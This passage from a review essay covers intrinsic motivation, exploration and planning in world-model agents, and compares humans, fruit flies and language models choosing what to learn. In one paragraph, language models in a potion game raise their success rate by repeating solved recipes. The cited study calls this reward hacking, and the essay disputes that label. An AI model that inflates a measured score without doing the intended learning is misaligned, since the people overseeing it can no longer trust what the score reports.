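Here $a$ is the plan, $c$ is what the agent has recently seen and done, $g_\tau$ is the noisy target, $f$ is the model's restoration and $\lambda_\tau$ is the weight on each noise level. A low score means the plan makes the target likely. At the highest noise level, noise hides the target completely, so the model's best output is the average future, and the score is then the ordinary squared latent distance.

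An average can be misleading when a plan might lead to either of two results. Suppose the target is at 0 on a line. One plan ends at 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its average is 5, and the squared distance from that average to the target is 25. Another plan always ends at 4, for a squared distance of 16. The second plan ranks higher under latent distance even though it never reaches the target, while the first ranks higher under a likelihood.

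In S-JEPA's test of this, a wall had two doorways, only one of them open, and the agent couldn't see which. The agent reached the target in 86% of attempts with the new score and 38% with DINO-WM's planner. When the agent could be sure which doorway was open, the new score had no advantage over latent distance.

Given a target image, a real robot arm completed 85 of 100 trials using S-JEPA's score and 60 using latent distance. Given typed instructions instead, it completed 94 with S-JEPA. In CALVIN, a simulated tabletop test, S-JEPA completed 57% of tasks from a target image, compared with 31% for latent distance, and 63% from instructions. S-JEPA also has a limited range. A model trained to predict half a second ahead was little better than chance at picking the right action for a target one or two seconds away.

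S-JEPA handles uncertain outcomes, and the adapter handles obstacles that make nearby states hard to reach. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) instead changes the latent space itself, training the encoder to make possible routes straighter so that ordinary distance better matches their length.

### Fewer possible targets

An agent can also avoid comparing every pair of images by planning among a small set of targets. Bagaria, de Mello Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Temporally Abstract Graph-based Models of the World*, have the agent build a skill graph as it explores. Each node is a group of states in which one of its skills ends, and each edge carries the probability that a skill takes the agent from one node to another. The agent expands the graph in four steps:

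1. Choose a node, favouring those from which it expects to find the most novelty and task reward.
2. Plan a route to that node along the edges.
3. Explore from there.
4. Make the most novel state it finds into a new node, if that state is unusually novel, and practise reaching it.

Bagaria and colleagues' agent learned several hard image-based tasks faster than one that only sought novelty. It failed a test with a locked door when they switched off planning. In a pinball maze, they gave it 10,000 targets it hadn't trained on, and it did better than an agent that learned to reach goals by relabelling its failures.

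The graph still needs a rule for when two images belong to the same node. Bagaria and colleagues use a standard image-matching program and accept any match that scores above 0.5. This might fail in front of the static screen, where each new pattern could look like a new node. It could also miss a small change that matters, such as one to the cabinet's lock. They point out that each skill is meant to control everything in the state at once, which may be unnecessary or impossible in a more complex world.

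The object-level maps of GX-Chen and colleagues reduce the choice further. If the building has ten doors and lamps in total, each with two possible conditions, it has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ object-level states. Each action sets one object to one condition, so the agent has only 20 actions to consider. The world model then has to predict only whether the change will succeed, not what the next image will look like.

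In a set of difficult dungeon games, the agent needed about a tenth as many steps as Dreamer did with the same map. Without the map, agents whose novelty or curiosity bonus depended on their whole experience did poorly even after 50 million steps. One whose bonus depended only on the current episode did better but still learned less efficiently than every agent that had the map. With the map, even a standard reinforcement learning program with no world model learned the games. This is strong evidence that a good description can matter more than the exploration rule, although the agents with the map also had ready-made skills for changing objects. In a separate test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a network to produce the map from 100,000 examples. It worked about as well as the original, but the labels in those examples came from a map that people had written.

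### Can an agent learn what matters?

All of these methods depend on someone's judgement. Bagaria and colleagues choose what counts as a match, GX-Chen and colleagues choose the objects, and Chahe and colleagues decide that distance from a recorded route matters. SCALE, the method in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), keeps the usual latent distance but trains it to reflect differences between states that someone has selected.

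Defenders of general rules reply that relying on time and control assumes much less than relying on a list of rooms or objects. The strongest support comes from *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026), which studies what an agent learns to represent when it seeks empowerment. The paper divides a state into three parts. In the building, the first is what the agent can change, such as the lights. The second is what it can't change but that affects what it can do, such as whether the power is on. The third is everything else, such as the static.

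Like other skill-discovery agents, the one Bastankhah and colleagues study trains a network to guess which skill the agent used from the state where it started and a state it reached later. They prove that the agent can maximize its empowerment with skills that ignore the third part of the state, the static. If the network keeps only the information it needs for its guesses, it ignores the static too, so a designer doesn't have to identify it.

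The network learns two representations. One groups starting states by what the agent can do next, and the other groups later states by how the agent could have reached them. Suppose a door is locked half the time, whatever the agent does to get there. The locked and unlocked doors are the same in the second representation but different in the first, because only the unlocked door lets the agent through.

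To test this, they added random numbers to the observations in a maze, in a world with a four-legged robot and in a simulated kitchen. Changing a real part of the state altered the representation about 1,000 times as much as changing the noise did. Agents that then learned tasks from this representation earned far more reward than those that learned from the noisy observations.

The proof that the representation keeps everything relevant to control holds only under strict conditions. The relevant part of the world must have no randomness, and for any two states there must be a starting state from which the agent can reach both in the same number of steps. Bastankhah and colleagues also prove that without such conditions, the two representations together can miss something relevant. Empowerment itself depends on the representation, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. In *Crafter*, they had to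 restrict it to the inventory.

A more basic problem is that a representation based on control can leave out things that are useful for a task. Suppose someone asks the agent to report when a warning light comes on. The agent can't change the light, and the light doesn't affect what the agent can do, so the representation would omit it.

A task may also need more precision than a general representation provides. Hara and Suzuki tested a simulated robot that had to bring its hand within 2 cm of a target while stacking cubes. Their estimates of the hand's position from the model's latent state were typically off by 3.2 cm. Training the model to record the positions of both the hand and the cube raised success from 30% to 35%, but training it on either alone did not help. Only the task's definition of success shows which positions matter and how exact they must be.

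An agent can therefore use general criteria to ignore differences that matter for almost no task, such as the static, and to recognize that a wall separates two similar views. These criteria can't determine how much the warning light matters compared with the cabinet's lock, because that depends on what people will ask for.

### Testing the rule and the representation separately

An experiment could measure how much an agent's choice of states depends on the rule and how much on the representation. It would pair each of several rules, such as novelty, learning progress and empowerment, with each of several representations, keeping the world model, environment and amount of experience the same. The agents would then attempt tasks chosen by people who didn't know which representations were being compared. Some tasks should depend on things the agent can't control, such as the warning light.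 If changing the representation altered the success rate by 25 percentage points on average and changing the rule altered it by 5, the choice of states would depend mostly on the representation.

Jiang and colleagues ran parts of this experiment by keeping their novelty reward and replacing temporal distance with distances based on two other kinds of features. This made no clear difference in a simple task with a key and a door, but temporal distance worked better in a more complicated maze where the key was inside a box.

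Keller and colleagues compared three curiosity rewards over nine settings. The average gain was 17.7% with the world model's own latent states, 12.8% with added features learned from actions, and 0.8% with features learned from which states occur close together in time. Time-based features worked best for Jiang and colleagues' novelty reward, but they were the worst of the three here. This hints that the best representation may depend on the reward rule, though the two studies also used different agents and environments. The experiment needs to test every combination of representation and rule, because varying one while keeping the other fixed could miss such a dependence.

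## Does self-chosen experience prepare an agent better than a set task

Suppose nobody will need the agent in the building for a month. Its owner could have it practise one job, such as carrying parts from the workshop to the hallway, or let it decide where to go. At the end of the month, somebody asks it to do something new.

People who favour self-chosen experience expect the second agent to handle most new requests better, because its world model covers more of the building. They also expect it to cope better when rewards are hard to find. Oudeyer (2018) argues in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that curiosity helps when rewards are rare or misleading, because a curious agent ignores them and keeps building varied skills. People who favour set tasks expect the first agent to do better whenever the new request resembles the old one, because it hasn't spent the month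 learning things it won't need. Some of them, such as Silver and colleagues, think one task in a rich enough world would give an agent broad experience anyway.

An experiment by Sekar and colleagues supports the first prediction. They trained a simulated cheetah to run forward, and its experience was of little use for learning other movements. But they tested only one kind of curiosity on one simulated body.

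### Twenty-four objectives in one agent

Keller and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent, Dreamer. They sorted the rewards into three families. Nine are curiosity rewards, which depend on a model's errors or uncertainty. Four are entropy rewards, given for visiting regions the agent has rarely seen. The other eleven, which they call competency rewards, include empowerment and skill discovery.

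The agent explores much as Plan2Explore does. The intrinsic reward does not directly affect how the world model learns, so it can improve the model only by leading the agent to better experience. Keller and colleagues paired each reward with three kinds of world model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct the current observation from its latent state, NE-Dreamer predicts the encoding of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches its latent state to the encoding of the current observation.

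| Test | Steps of exploration | What the agent then had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot control | 1 million | 25 movement tasks, using readings from the body's joints |
| Zero-shot control | 5 million | Play *Craftax Classic*, a remake of *Crafter*, from images |
| Transfer | 1 million | Make a two-legged walker stand, walk and run |
| Transfer | 1 million | Use a robot arm on a kettle, a light switch and a sliding cabinet |
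| Few-shot adaptation | 1 million | Learn to make the walker run in 200,000 steps |
| Few-shot adaptation | 5 million | Learn *Craftax Classic* in 500,000 steps |

The agent was "zero-shot" in the sense that it had never practised the task, but it did have information about what the task rewarded. While it explored, a separate part of it learned from the task's rewards which states would earn reward, and trained a task policy in imagination. These rewards had no influence on where the agent went.

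On the 25 movement tasks, many of the methods matched agents that had trained on the task. In *Craftax Classic*, the best method reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score, and many entropy and competency methods did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the game rather than to the use of images, because the walker agents also did well from images. A body moves according to regular physics, which a model can learn from almost any movement, whereas making a stone pickaxe in the game requires finding several materials and combining them in the right order.

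For few-shot adaptation, they kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the task policy and reward predictor with untrained ones. The best agent had explored *Craftax Classic* with Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice it scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. That agent needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up, so exploration cut the practice needed by a factor of about six.

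That factor leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. With those included, the exploring agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the other agent reached in 3.1 million by practising the task from the start. If exploration saved as many steps on every new task, two tasks would take 6.0 million steps with exploration and 6.2 million without, so exploring would reduce the total from the second task onward. The estimate is rough, partly because Keller and colleagues scored the two agents in slightly different ways.

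The walker transfer test comes closest to answering this section's question. It compares self-directed agents with an agent that collected experience while learning to stand, and uses each agent's experience to train policies for walking and running. The best self-directed agents did almost as well as agents trained directly on each task. However, learning to stand is poor preparation for walking or running, because an agent rewarded for staying upright has little reason to take a step. An agent that had practised running would have been a stronger comparison.

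The kitchen results were less consistent. An agent that explored with random network distillation opened the microwave in every trial, but no method opened the hinged cabinet. Only Proto-RL operated the bottom burner, in 20% of trials.

### Why more practice in imagination hurt

The agent's new policy could practise a task inside the world model before practising it for real. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates inside the model. For the walker, more updates improved both the first attempt and the result after real practice. In *Craftax Classic*, 50,000 updates gave a better first attempt than 5,000 but a worse result after real practice. With 500,000, the first attempt was no better and the result after real practice was much worse.

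They attribute this to the model predicting familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly. Suppose the agent has often gathered wood but has never made an iron tool. Inside the model, gathering wood reliably earns reward, but the model can't predict what reward an iron tool would bring. Each further update makes the policy favor wood more strongly. When real practice starts, the agent keeps gathering wood and collects little of the experience that would correct the model.

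This is plausible, but the policy with 500,000 updates had trained during exploration, while the world model was still changing. The other two started from scratch on the finished model. This difference could explain part of the steepest drop, but not the smaller drop between 5,000 and 50,000 updates, since both of those policies trained on the finished model.

### Whether curiosity wins

According to the study's abstract, curiosity combined with a world model that reconstructs its observations was the strongest family overall. This conclusion is based on a summary score described in the appendix. Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 methods in each of six settings and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100. They then averaged the scores of the best four methods in each family, using whichever world model worked best for that family. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53.

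Comparing only the best four methods from each family favours large families. It left out the five weakest of the nine curiosity methods and the seven weakest of the eleven competency methods, but none of the four entropy methods. If the families didn't differ at all and each method kept the same rank in every setting, curiosity would score about 77 on average, competency about 82 and entropy 50. Selection alone could then produce a gap larger than the 18 points between curiosity and entropy. The effect would be smaller in practice, because ranks varied between settings. This selection effect makes the weak result for competency more convincing, because that family had the most methods to choose from.

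The result also depends on what counts as curiosity. The appendix lists random network distillation and Never Give Up under curiosity, although both measure how unfamiliar a state is. In their text, Keller and colleagues quote average gains for ten methods:

| Method | Family in the study | What it rewards | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | Distance from stored states | 25.8% |
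| Never Give Up | Curiosity | Novelty, within the episode and over a lifetime | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity | Novelty over a lifetime | 20.1% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | Differences between several models' predictions | 19.8% |
| MAX | Curiosity | The same, with predicted probabilities | 18.0% |
| Vanilla Curiosity | Curiosity | Prediction error | 17.7% |
| ICM | Curiosity | Prediction error in features learned from actions | 12.8% |
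| CIG | Curiosity | Disagreement beyond that found earlier in the same plan | 10.7% |
| C-TeC | Curiosity | Surprising futures, in features based on time | 0.8% |
| APT variant | Entropy | Distance from stored states | −1.7% |

According to the appendix, these figures cover adaptation only. They are averages over nine settings: the walker with joint readings, the walker with images and *Craftax Classic*, each with three world models. A gain of 20% means the agent outscored one trained from scratch by 20% of the task-trained agent's score.

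The top three all reward novelty. The lead is small, and with nine settings the difference between 25.8% and 19.8% could be chance. Proto-RL and the APT variant belong to the same family and both reward distance from stored states, yet they are 27.5 points apart. They learn the features used to measure distance in different ways and compare against different stored states, and these choices seem to matter more than the family.

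Curiosity in the narrower sense did better on first attempts. Plain prediction error was among the best methods in *Craftax Classic*, and disagreement was among the best on the movement tasks. The study supports seeking the unfamiliar or the unpredictable over control, but it doesn't show that curiosity beats novelty.

Even the result against control has limits. The empowerment rewards measured control only one action ahead. The task policies couldn't use the skills the agents had learned, so the test measured only how useful the agents' experience was to a world model. None of the 24 methods had the agent set and practise its own goals.

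The environment also matters. Mantiuk and colleagues let Dreamer agents explore small grid worlds without a task and then gave them tasks in new layouts. Agents that had sought novelty or information gain did best where the world was predictable. Where walls or obstacles moved at random, agents that had sought empowerment did better, and agents rewarded for both empowerment and information gain generally did at least as well as those rewarded for only one.

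### Earlier benchmarks

The results for self-chosen experience were much weaker in 2021. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*) to compare eight methods on twelve tasks with a walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each agent explored for up to 2 million steps without a task and then practised a task for 100,000. The best methods reached 40–70% of the score of an agent that had practised the task for 2 million steps.

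When agents received exact readings of the body's state, starting from scratch worked about as well as most of the methods. Exploration helped more when agents had to learn from images. In 9 of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer either didn't help the agent or made it worse. Laskin and colleagues considered this perhaps the biggest drawback of the methods, because an agent that learns without a task should benefit from more time.

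These agents carried over a policy rather than a world model. A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) used a world model learned from images and came close to the best possible scores. It also noted that the benchmark makes this easy because the agent explores almost the same environment in which it is later tested.

In their large study of curiosity in games, Burda and colleagues mostly measured the scores that curious agents earned incidentally. They hid the end of each game from the agent, because in some games an agent rewarded only for staying alive already scores well. Signalling the agent's death would therefore have given it some information about the task.

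Burda and colleagues also gave some agents a task. In a simulated maze of nine rooms, the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward only on arrival. Without a curiosity bonus, it found the goal in none of the trials. With one, it learned in most trials to reach the goal every time. The bonus also raised scores in four of five Atari games with rare rewards. They did not expect it to help in games that award points constantly, because ordinary reinforcement learning works well there.

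In another of their tests, an agent that had explored the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* out of curiosity got further in the second level than one that started there from scratch. The benefit was weaker in the third level, which has different colours. There, features learned from the agent's actions carried over, but those of a fixed random network didn't.

### One hard goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found that an agent with a distant goal can explore without a separate reason to do so, contrary to what the maze result seems to show. They gave the agent one image-like description of a final state, such as a peg inside a hole, and told it to aim for that state in every episode. It received no reward, demonstration or easier goal.

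Three of their tasks used a robot arm, and the fourth was a spiral maze. An arm that moved at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes. The agent with the fixed goal first succeeded after the following number of attempts, on average:

| Task | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 |
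| Put a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

Long before that, the arm had learned to move its hand around, then to push the object, then to pick it up. It also did things unrelated to the goal, such as flipping the lid over. In all four tasks, it did better than an agent that practised a mix of easy, medium and hard goals designed by people.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, worked out why. The agent learns a representation $\psi(s)$ of each state by telling states that follow one another from states paired at random. They prove that, if training arranges the representations in a certain way, the agent's objective equals

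$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)\Big],$$

where $\psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)$ measures how closely the state at step $t$ resembles the goal $g$. The agent therefore earns a hidden reward for being in places that look like the goal to it.

At first, the representation of nearly every state resembles that of the goal. Suppose all five rooms in the building start with a resemblance of 0.9. As the agent searches the hallway and the closet without finding the goal, training pulls their representations away from the goal's, and their resemblance drops to 0.1. The workshop is still at 0.9, so the agent goes there next. Once it finds the goal, resemblance rises along the successful route, and the agent takes that route again. The effect also appeared in a simple version that stored its representations in a table, so it doesn't depend on a neural network.

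The method stopped working well when Liu and colleagues replaced the product of two representations with a single network that took the state, action and goal together. The agent also needed to train on many other goals using its stored experience, even though it only ever aimed for one. When given an impossible goal in a maze, it moved toward the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

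Their result weakens the argument that a set goal leaves an agent with no way to explore. It is less informative about preparation, because they tested each agent on the goal it had practised. Moving the object by up to 5 cm hardly affected the agent when done before an episode and affected it somewhat more when done partway through, but the task was still the same.

### What it takes to be ready for any reward

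In worlds with few enough states to list, we can work out mathematically how much an agent must see to be ready for every possible task. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the problem into two phases. The agent first explores without any reward. Then someone reveals a reward, and the agent must find a nearly optimal policy for it without collecting more data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as examples a robot arm with dozens of jobs and drug trials that researchers later reanalyse for an outcome they hadn't planned to study.

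The agent needs enough data about every action in every state that it can reach with reasonable probability. A state that even the best policy reaches once in a million episodes can add almost nothing to the expected reward, so the agent can ignore it. The method has four steps:

1. For each state and each moment in an episode, set a reward of 1 for being there at that moment, and learn policies that earn it.
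2. Choose among these policies at random, and record what happens.
3. Use the records to estimate the probability of each next state after each action.
4. When the real reward arrives, plan with these estimates.

In the first step, the agent targets each state in turn. Visiting all states as evenly as possible would in principle give similar coverage, but Jin and colleagues calculate that the amount of data an earlier method needs to do this grows with the fifth power of the number of states.

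Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled the cost in the case where the world's rules can change during an episode. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is

$$\frac{S^2AH^3}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{for any reward},\qquad \frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{for one known reward}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode, and $\epsilon$ how far the agent's expected total reward may fall short of the best possible. Preparing for any task takes $S$ times as much experience as preparing for one set task, so an agent with 1,000 states needs 1,000 times as much.

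The extra factor arises because a known reward lets the agent summarise what follows an action in one number, its average value. To be ready for any reward, the agent has to know the probability of each of the $S$ possible next states, since the reward might depend on the states whose probabilities it has estimated badly.

An agent exploring without a set task needs far fewer extra episodes if someone can list the possible tasks. Ridel and Cohen show that for a list of moderate size, a sufficiently accurate agent needs about as many episodes as for a single known reward. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the number of tasks affects the exploration bonus only through its logarithm, which triples when the number of tasks goes from 10 to 1,000. The need for extra episodes can also disappear when the world has a simple structure. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than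 Reward-Aware RL* (2022) proves this for worlds whose rules and rewards are linear functions of known features.

These are mostly worst-case guarantees, and they don't carry over directly to an agent with a camera. But they suggest that an owner who can name a hundred possible jobs should have the agent explore with those jobs in mind, even if the owner doesn't know which will come up.

### When a set task is the better teacher

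A set task prepares an agent better when later tasks will be similar and reward comes often. In *Craftax Classic*, self-directed agents explored for 5 million steps, then scored about half as much as the task-trained agent on their first attempt. The task-trained agent needed 3.1 million steps to match their best score after adaptation, so spending the 5 million steps on the task would probably have produced a higher score. Self-chosen experience prepares an agent better when it will face many tasks unlike any its owner would have thought to set. Its advantage when rewards are rare is less clear than the maze results suggest, because giving an agent one fixed goal can also make it explore.

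The missing comparison is with an agent that practises many set tasks. Pappalardo came close to it in small grid worlds. Agents that practised their own goals before training on a large collection of set tasks did better on new tasks than agents that trained only on the set tasks, for up to 5 billion steps of that training. But the earlier practice could itself take up to 5 billion steps, plus a quarter as many again for the policy that searched for goals. The agents without this practice might have caught up if they had spent those extra steps on more set tasks.

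A fair experiment would give every agent the same world model and the same total number of steps, including exploration. One agent would choose its own experience, one would practise a single task, one would pursue a single hard goal, and one would rotate among twenty varied tasks written by people. All four would then attempt new tasks written by someone who hadn't seen those twenty. If the agent with twenty tasks did as well as the self-directed one, the owner of the building could prepare an agent for the end of the month by writing a list of varied tasks.

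## What people, animals and language models choose when nobody sets a goal

People often get to know an unfamiliar place well without anyone telling them what to do there, so whatever guides them might also suit an agent. A person left alone in the five-room building would go to the closet if they were drawn to novelty, the workshop if they followed their own learning progress, and the control desk if they wanted control. Researchers have looked for such preferences in people, flies and language models.

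### Twenty minutes of undirected play

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play *Crafter*, the survival game in which Ji and colleagues tested their empowerment agent. A short video explained the controls, but nobody mentioned a goal and the screen showed no score. Players had up to 20 minutes. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average and children over 1,300.

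The experimenters also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. APT agents earned reward for varying the states they visited, and NovelD agents for moving from familiar states to new ones. The third kind earned a reward of 1 for each achievement, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, the first time they reached it in an episode, and gained or lost 0.1 when their health changed.

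The agents rewarded for achievements beat the two intrinsically motivated kinds, APT and NovelD, on most of the study's five scores. They matched adults in achievements per episode, which is nearly what they had trained to maximise. Adults beat APT and NovelD on every score with well under 1% of the practice, though the adults already knew what trees and axes are for. NovelD agents did about as well as children but covered less of the map.

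Lidayan and colleagues treat NovelD as a reward for information gain, but NovelD measures novelty, using random network distillation. Their study therefore compares two ways of seeking unfamiliar states. It includes no agent that seeks empowerment, because that would have taken too much computation.

The experimenters measured the entropy of the states each player and agent visited, the information they gained and the empowerment they experienced. They described a state by what the player was facing and carrying, and by any improvement in the player's condition. Adults who scored higher on any of the three measures tended to earn more achievements. Among children, this was true of entropy and empowerment but not of information gain.

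The finding about information gain has changed between versions of the study. A workshop version, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), linked all three measures to progress. In the preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan and colleagues found a consistent link only for entropy and empowerment. The journal article reports a link for information gain in adults, although it describes the same players, formulas and states as the preprint. Its main text doesn't explain the change. Part of the difference may be in the reporting, since a link found only in adults wouldn't count as consistent. But the preprint also reported that information gain did not correlate with human scores, so the analysis probably changed too. With about 25 people in each group, a small change can make a weak link significant. The result is too unstable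 to count as evidence for or against curiosity.

The measure also depends little on what a player learns. It counts how often a player has tried each action in each state, so the first try adds 1 bit and the second adds 0.58, whatever the result. A child who presses every button in front of a tree scores well, even if most of the buttons do nothing. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may try as many things as adults but have a poorer idea of what will work.

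### Why variety levels off and control keeps rising

In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide exploration early and control may guide it later. But the study adds up empowerment over all the states a player has experienced, so the curves could have these shapes even if players never changed what they were looking for.

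Suppose a player discovers ten new states a minute, visits them all equally often and learns to produce two different outcomes in each:

| Minutes of play | States discovered | Entropy | Total empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 5.6 bits | 50 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 6.6 bits | 100 bits |
| 20 | 200 | 7.6 bits | 200 bits |

Each time the number of states doubles, entropy rises by only 1 bit, while total empowerment also doubles. This player explores in the same way throughout.

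The link with achievements has a similar problem. Making a pickaxe changes what the player is carrying, which creates a new state and gives the player new things to do. Progress in the game therefore tends to raise both measures, whatever the player wants. Someone who only wanted to survive the night, or who made tools because the game resembles *Minecraft*, could score high on both. The correlations are consistent with people seeking variety or control, but they don't show that people do.

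Some of the children talked to themselves as they played, saying things like "I need meat!" Among the ten who said enough to analyse, those who expressed goals in a larger share of their remarks reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. This fits the view that agents should set their own goals, but ten children is a very small sample. Children who were more absorbed in the game may also have been more likely to talk about what they wanted.

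### Whether people follow their own progress

An experiment can separate the views better by offering activities for which they predict different choices. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people chose among four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a person picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods that monster liked. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the answer. In the fourth, the answer was random, like the static on the building's screen.

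Everyone tried each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. One group could choose as they wished, while the other was told to learn as much as possible for a test. They divided their time like this:

| What determined the food | Free to choose | Preparing for a test |
|---|---|---|
| The only feature that varied | 33% | 21% |
| One of two features | 21% | 19% |
| Two features together | 22% | 23% |
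| Nothing | 23% | 37% |

An agent that followed learning progress perfectly would soon abandon the random family. But the people preparing for a test spent more time on that family than on any other, perhaps because their low scores suggested they had the most left to learn there. Luck can also look like progress, since about 15% of people would guess at least ten of their first 15 right by chance.

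Learning progress still helped explain which family people chose next. The models that best predicted these choices included both learning progress and current success rate, which people used to avoid easy families. Nearly three in ten of the people who were free to choose mastered all three learnable families, although nobody had asked them to learn anything. In both groups, people who tended to choose families of intermediate difficulty learned the most.

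Later work separates the decision to leave an activity from the choice of the next one. According to *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), people tended to stay with an activity while their predictions were improving and became more likely to leave as the improvement slowed. They then chose the next activity by how new it looked and how much progress they expected to make. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found similar preferences in 102 four-year-olds who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. Children whose choices depended more on progress also learned better.

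These results suggest that people combine novelty and learning progress, and earlier evidence suggests they also have some less efficient habits. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, found that people moved gradually from easier to harder games but also sampled the hardest ones, even when these were far too difficult for them. People also repeated games much more often than chance would predict, as if to practise.

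Evidence that people seek control comes from *Little Alchemy*, a game in which players combine elements to create new ones, such as clay from stone and mud. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* describes earlier work in which adults tried to make elements that would allow further combinations. This is a loose form of empowerment, since it counts future options without measuring control in bits. The behavior is also hard to distinguish from a longer-term search for novelty, because an element with many uses leads to more new elements.

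### Matching a fruit fly

Researchers can compare an agent's behaviour and internal activity with recordings from a real animal's brain. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 20 intrinsic rewards in a detailed simulation of a fruit fly's body. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven movements: walking forward, turning gently or sharply to either side, stopping or grooming.

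Kutscher and colleagues compared the trained agents with real flies that had walked on a ball in the dark, with their heads held still, while a microscope recorded their brain activity. In one region, the difference in activity between the left and right sides weakly predicted which way a fly would turn 8 to 15 seconds later. The researchers put the agents on a simulated ball and tested whether the agents' internal activity also predicted their turns.

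DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning skills an observer can tell apart, matched the flies' behaviour and brain activity best overall. Some flies turned mostly left and others mostly right, and DIAYN's skills differed in much the same way. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that this variety helps a fly population cover more ground.

The match may have a simpler explanation. DIAYN assigns the agent a skill and keeps it fixed, so if the skill is to turn mostly left, the agent's internal activity will predict left turns well in advance. Other skill-discovery methods in the comparison also do this, however, so it can't fully explain why DIAYN did best. The comparison between individuals is also indirect, because a single DIAYN agent learns all of its skills, whereas each fly showed one pattern of turning, which might come from its genes or development.

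In the large study by Keller and colleagues, rewards for control and skills prepared agents for later tasks less well than any other family of rewards. So a reward that describes an animal's movements well may not be the best one for training an agent.

### Language models choosing what to learn

Some researchers use language models to choose goals on people's behalf, because the models have learned from a great deal of human writing, including descriptions of what people find interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the models choose goals as people do, using a potion game that 175 people had already played.

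On each turn, the player picked one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, an ordered list of two or four ingredients. Some recipes were parts of others. After a short practice, players had 144 free turns and then a surprise test on every potion. Five models played a text version 50 times each: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments.

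People spread their choices widely and gradually learned the recipes. They succeeded on 40% of their free turns and 64% of the test turns on the same potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people on the free turns but did worse on the test, because they kept making potions they had already solved. Finding a two-ingredient recipe takes at most 12 guesses, so a player who solved one and then repeated it would succeed on at least 133 of the 144 turns, or 92%, while knowing only one recipe in six.

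This behaviour shows that the two models chose differently from people, but Molinaro and colleagues' name for it, reward hacking, seems too strong, since nobody had asked the players to learn every recipe. Claude and Centaur did poorly even on the free turns. Gemini came closest to human choices and learned nearly every recipe, but its runs varied less than people did. Most of the models favoured the first potion on the list, a bias that people didn't show. None of the models tested ingredients in the orderly sequences that many people used.

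Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as university students, brought them only a little closer to people. Replacing the potions with invented words left most of the results unchanged. When acrobatic moves replaced the potions, however, Claude tested possible recipes more effectively and succeeded much more often. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. But the study is good evidence that a model can know a lot about human interests without choosing the way people do.

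### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave language models more freedom. They put 13 separate copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Eko ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and controlled its body with six text commands, including jump, place and throw. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire. Every hour, the experimenters reset the island and the agent's conversation. Only the agent's files, including its notes on what it had done and learned, carried over.

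The agents built towers, climbed, bowled the rock at cubes, and laid out letters, hearts and constellations. One lost the ring in the ocean and built a heart in its memory. Another cancelled its juggling record after finding that the cubes had never left its hands. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire. Another never climbed a platform but drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking a list of its earlier drawings to avoid repeats. Sometimes agents rested, answering each prompt to continue with a single dot.

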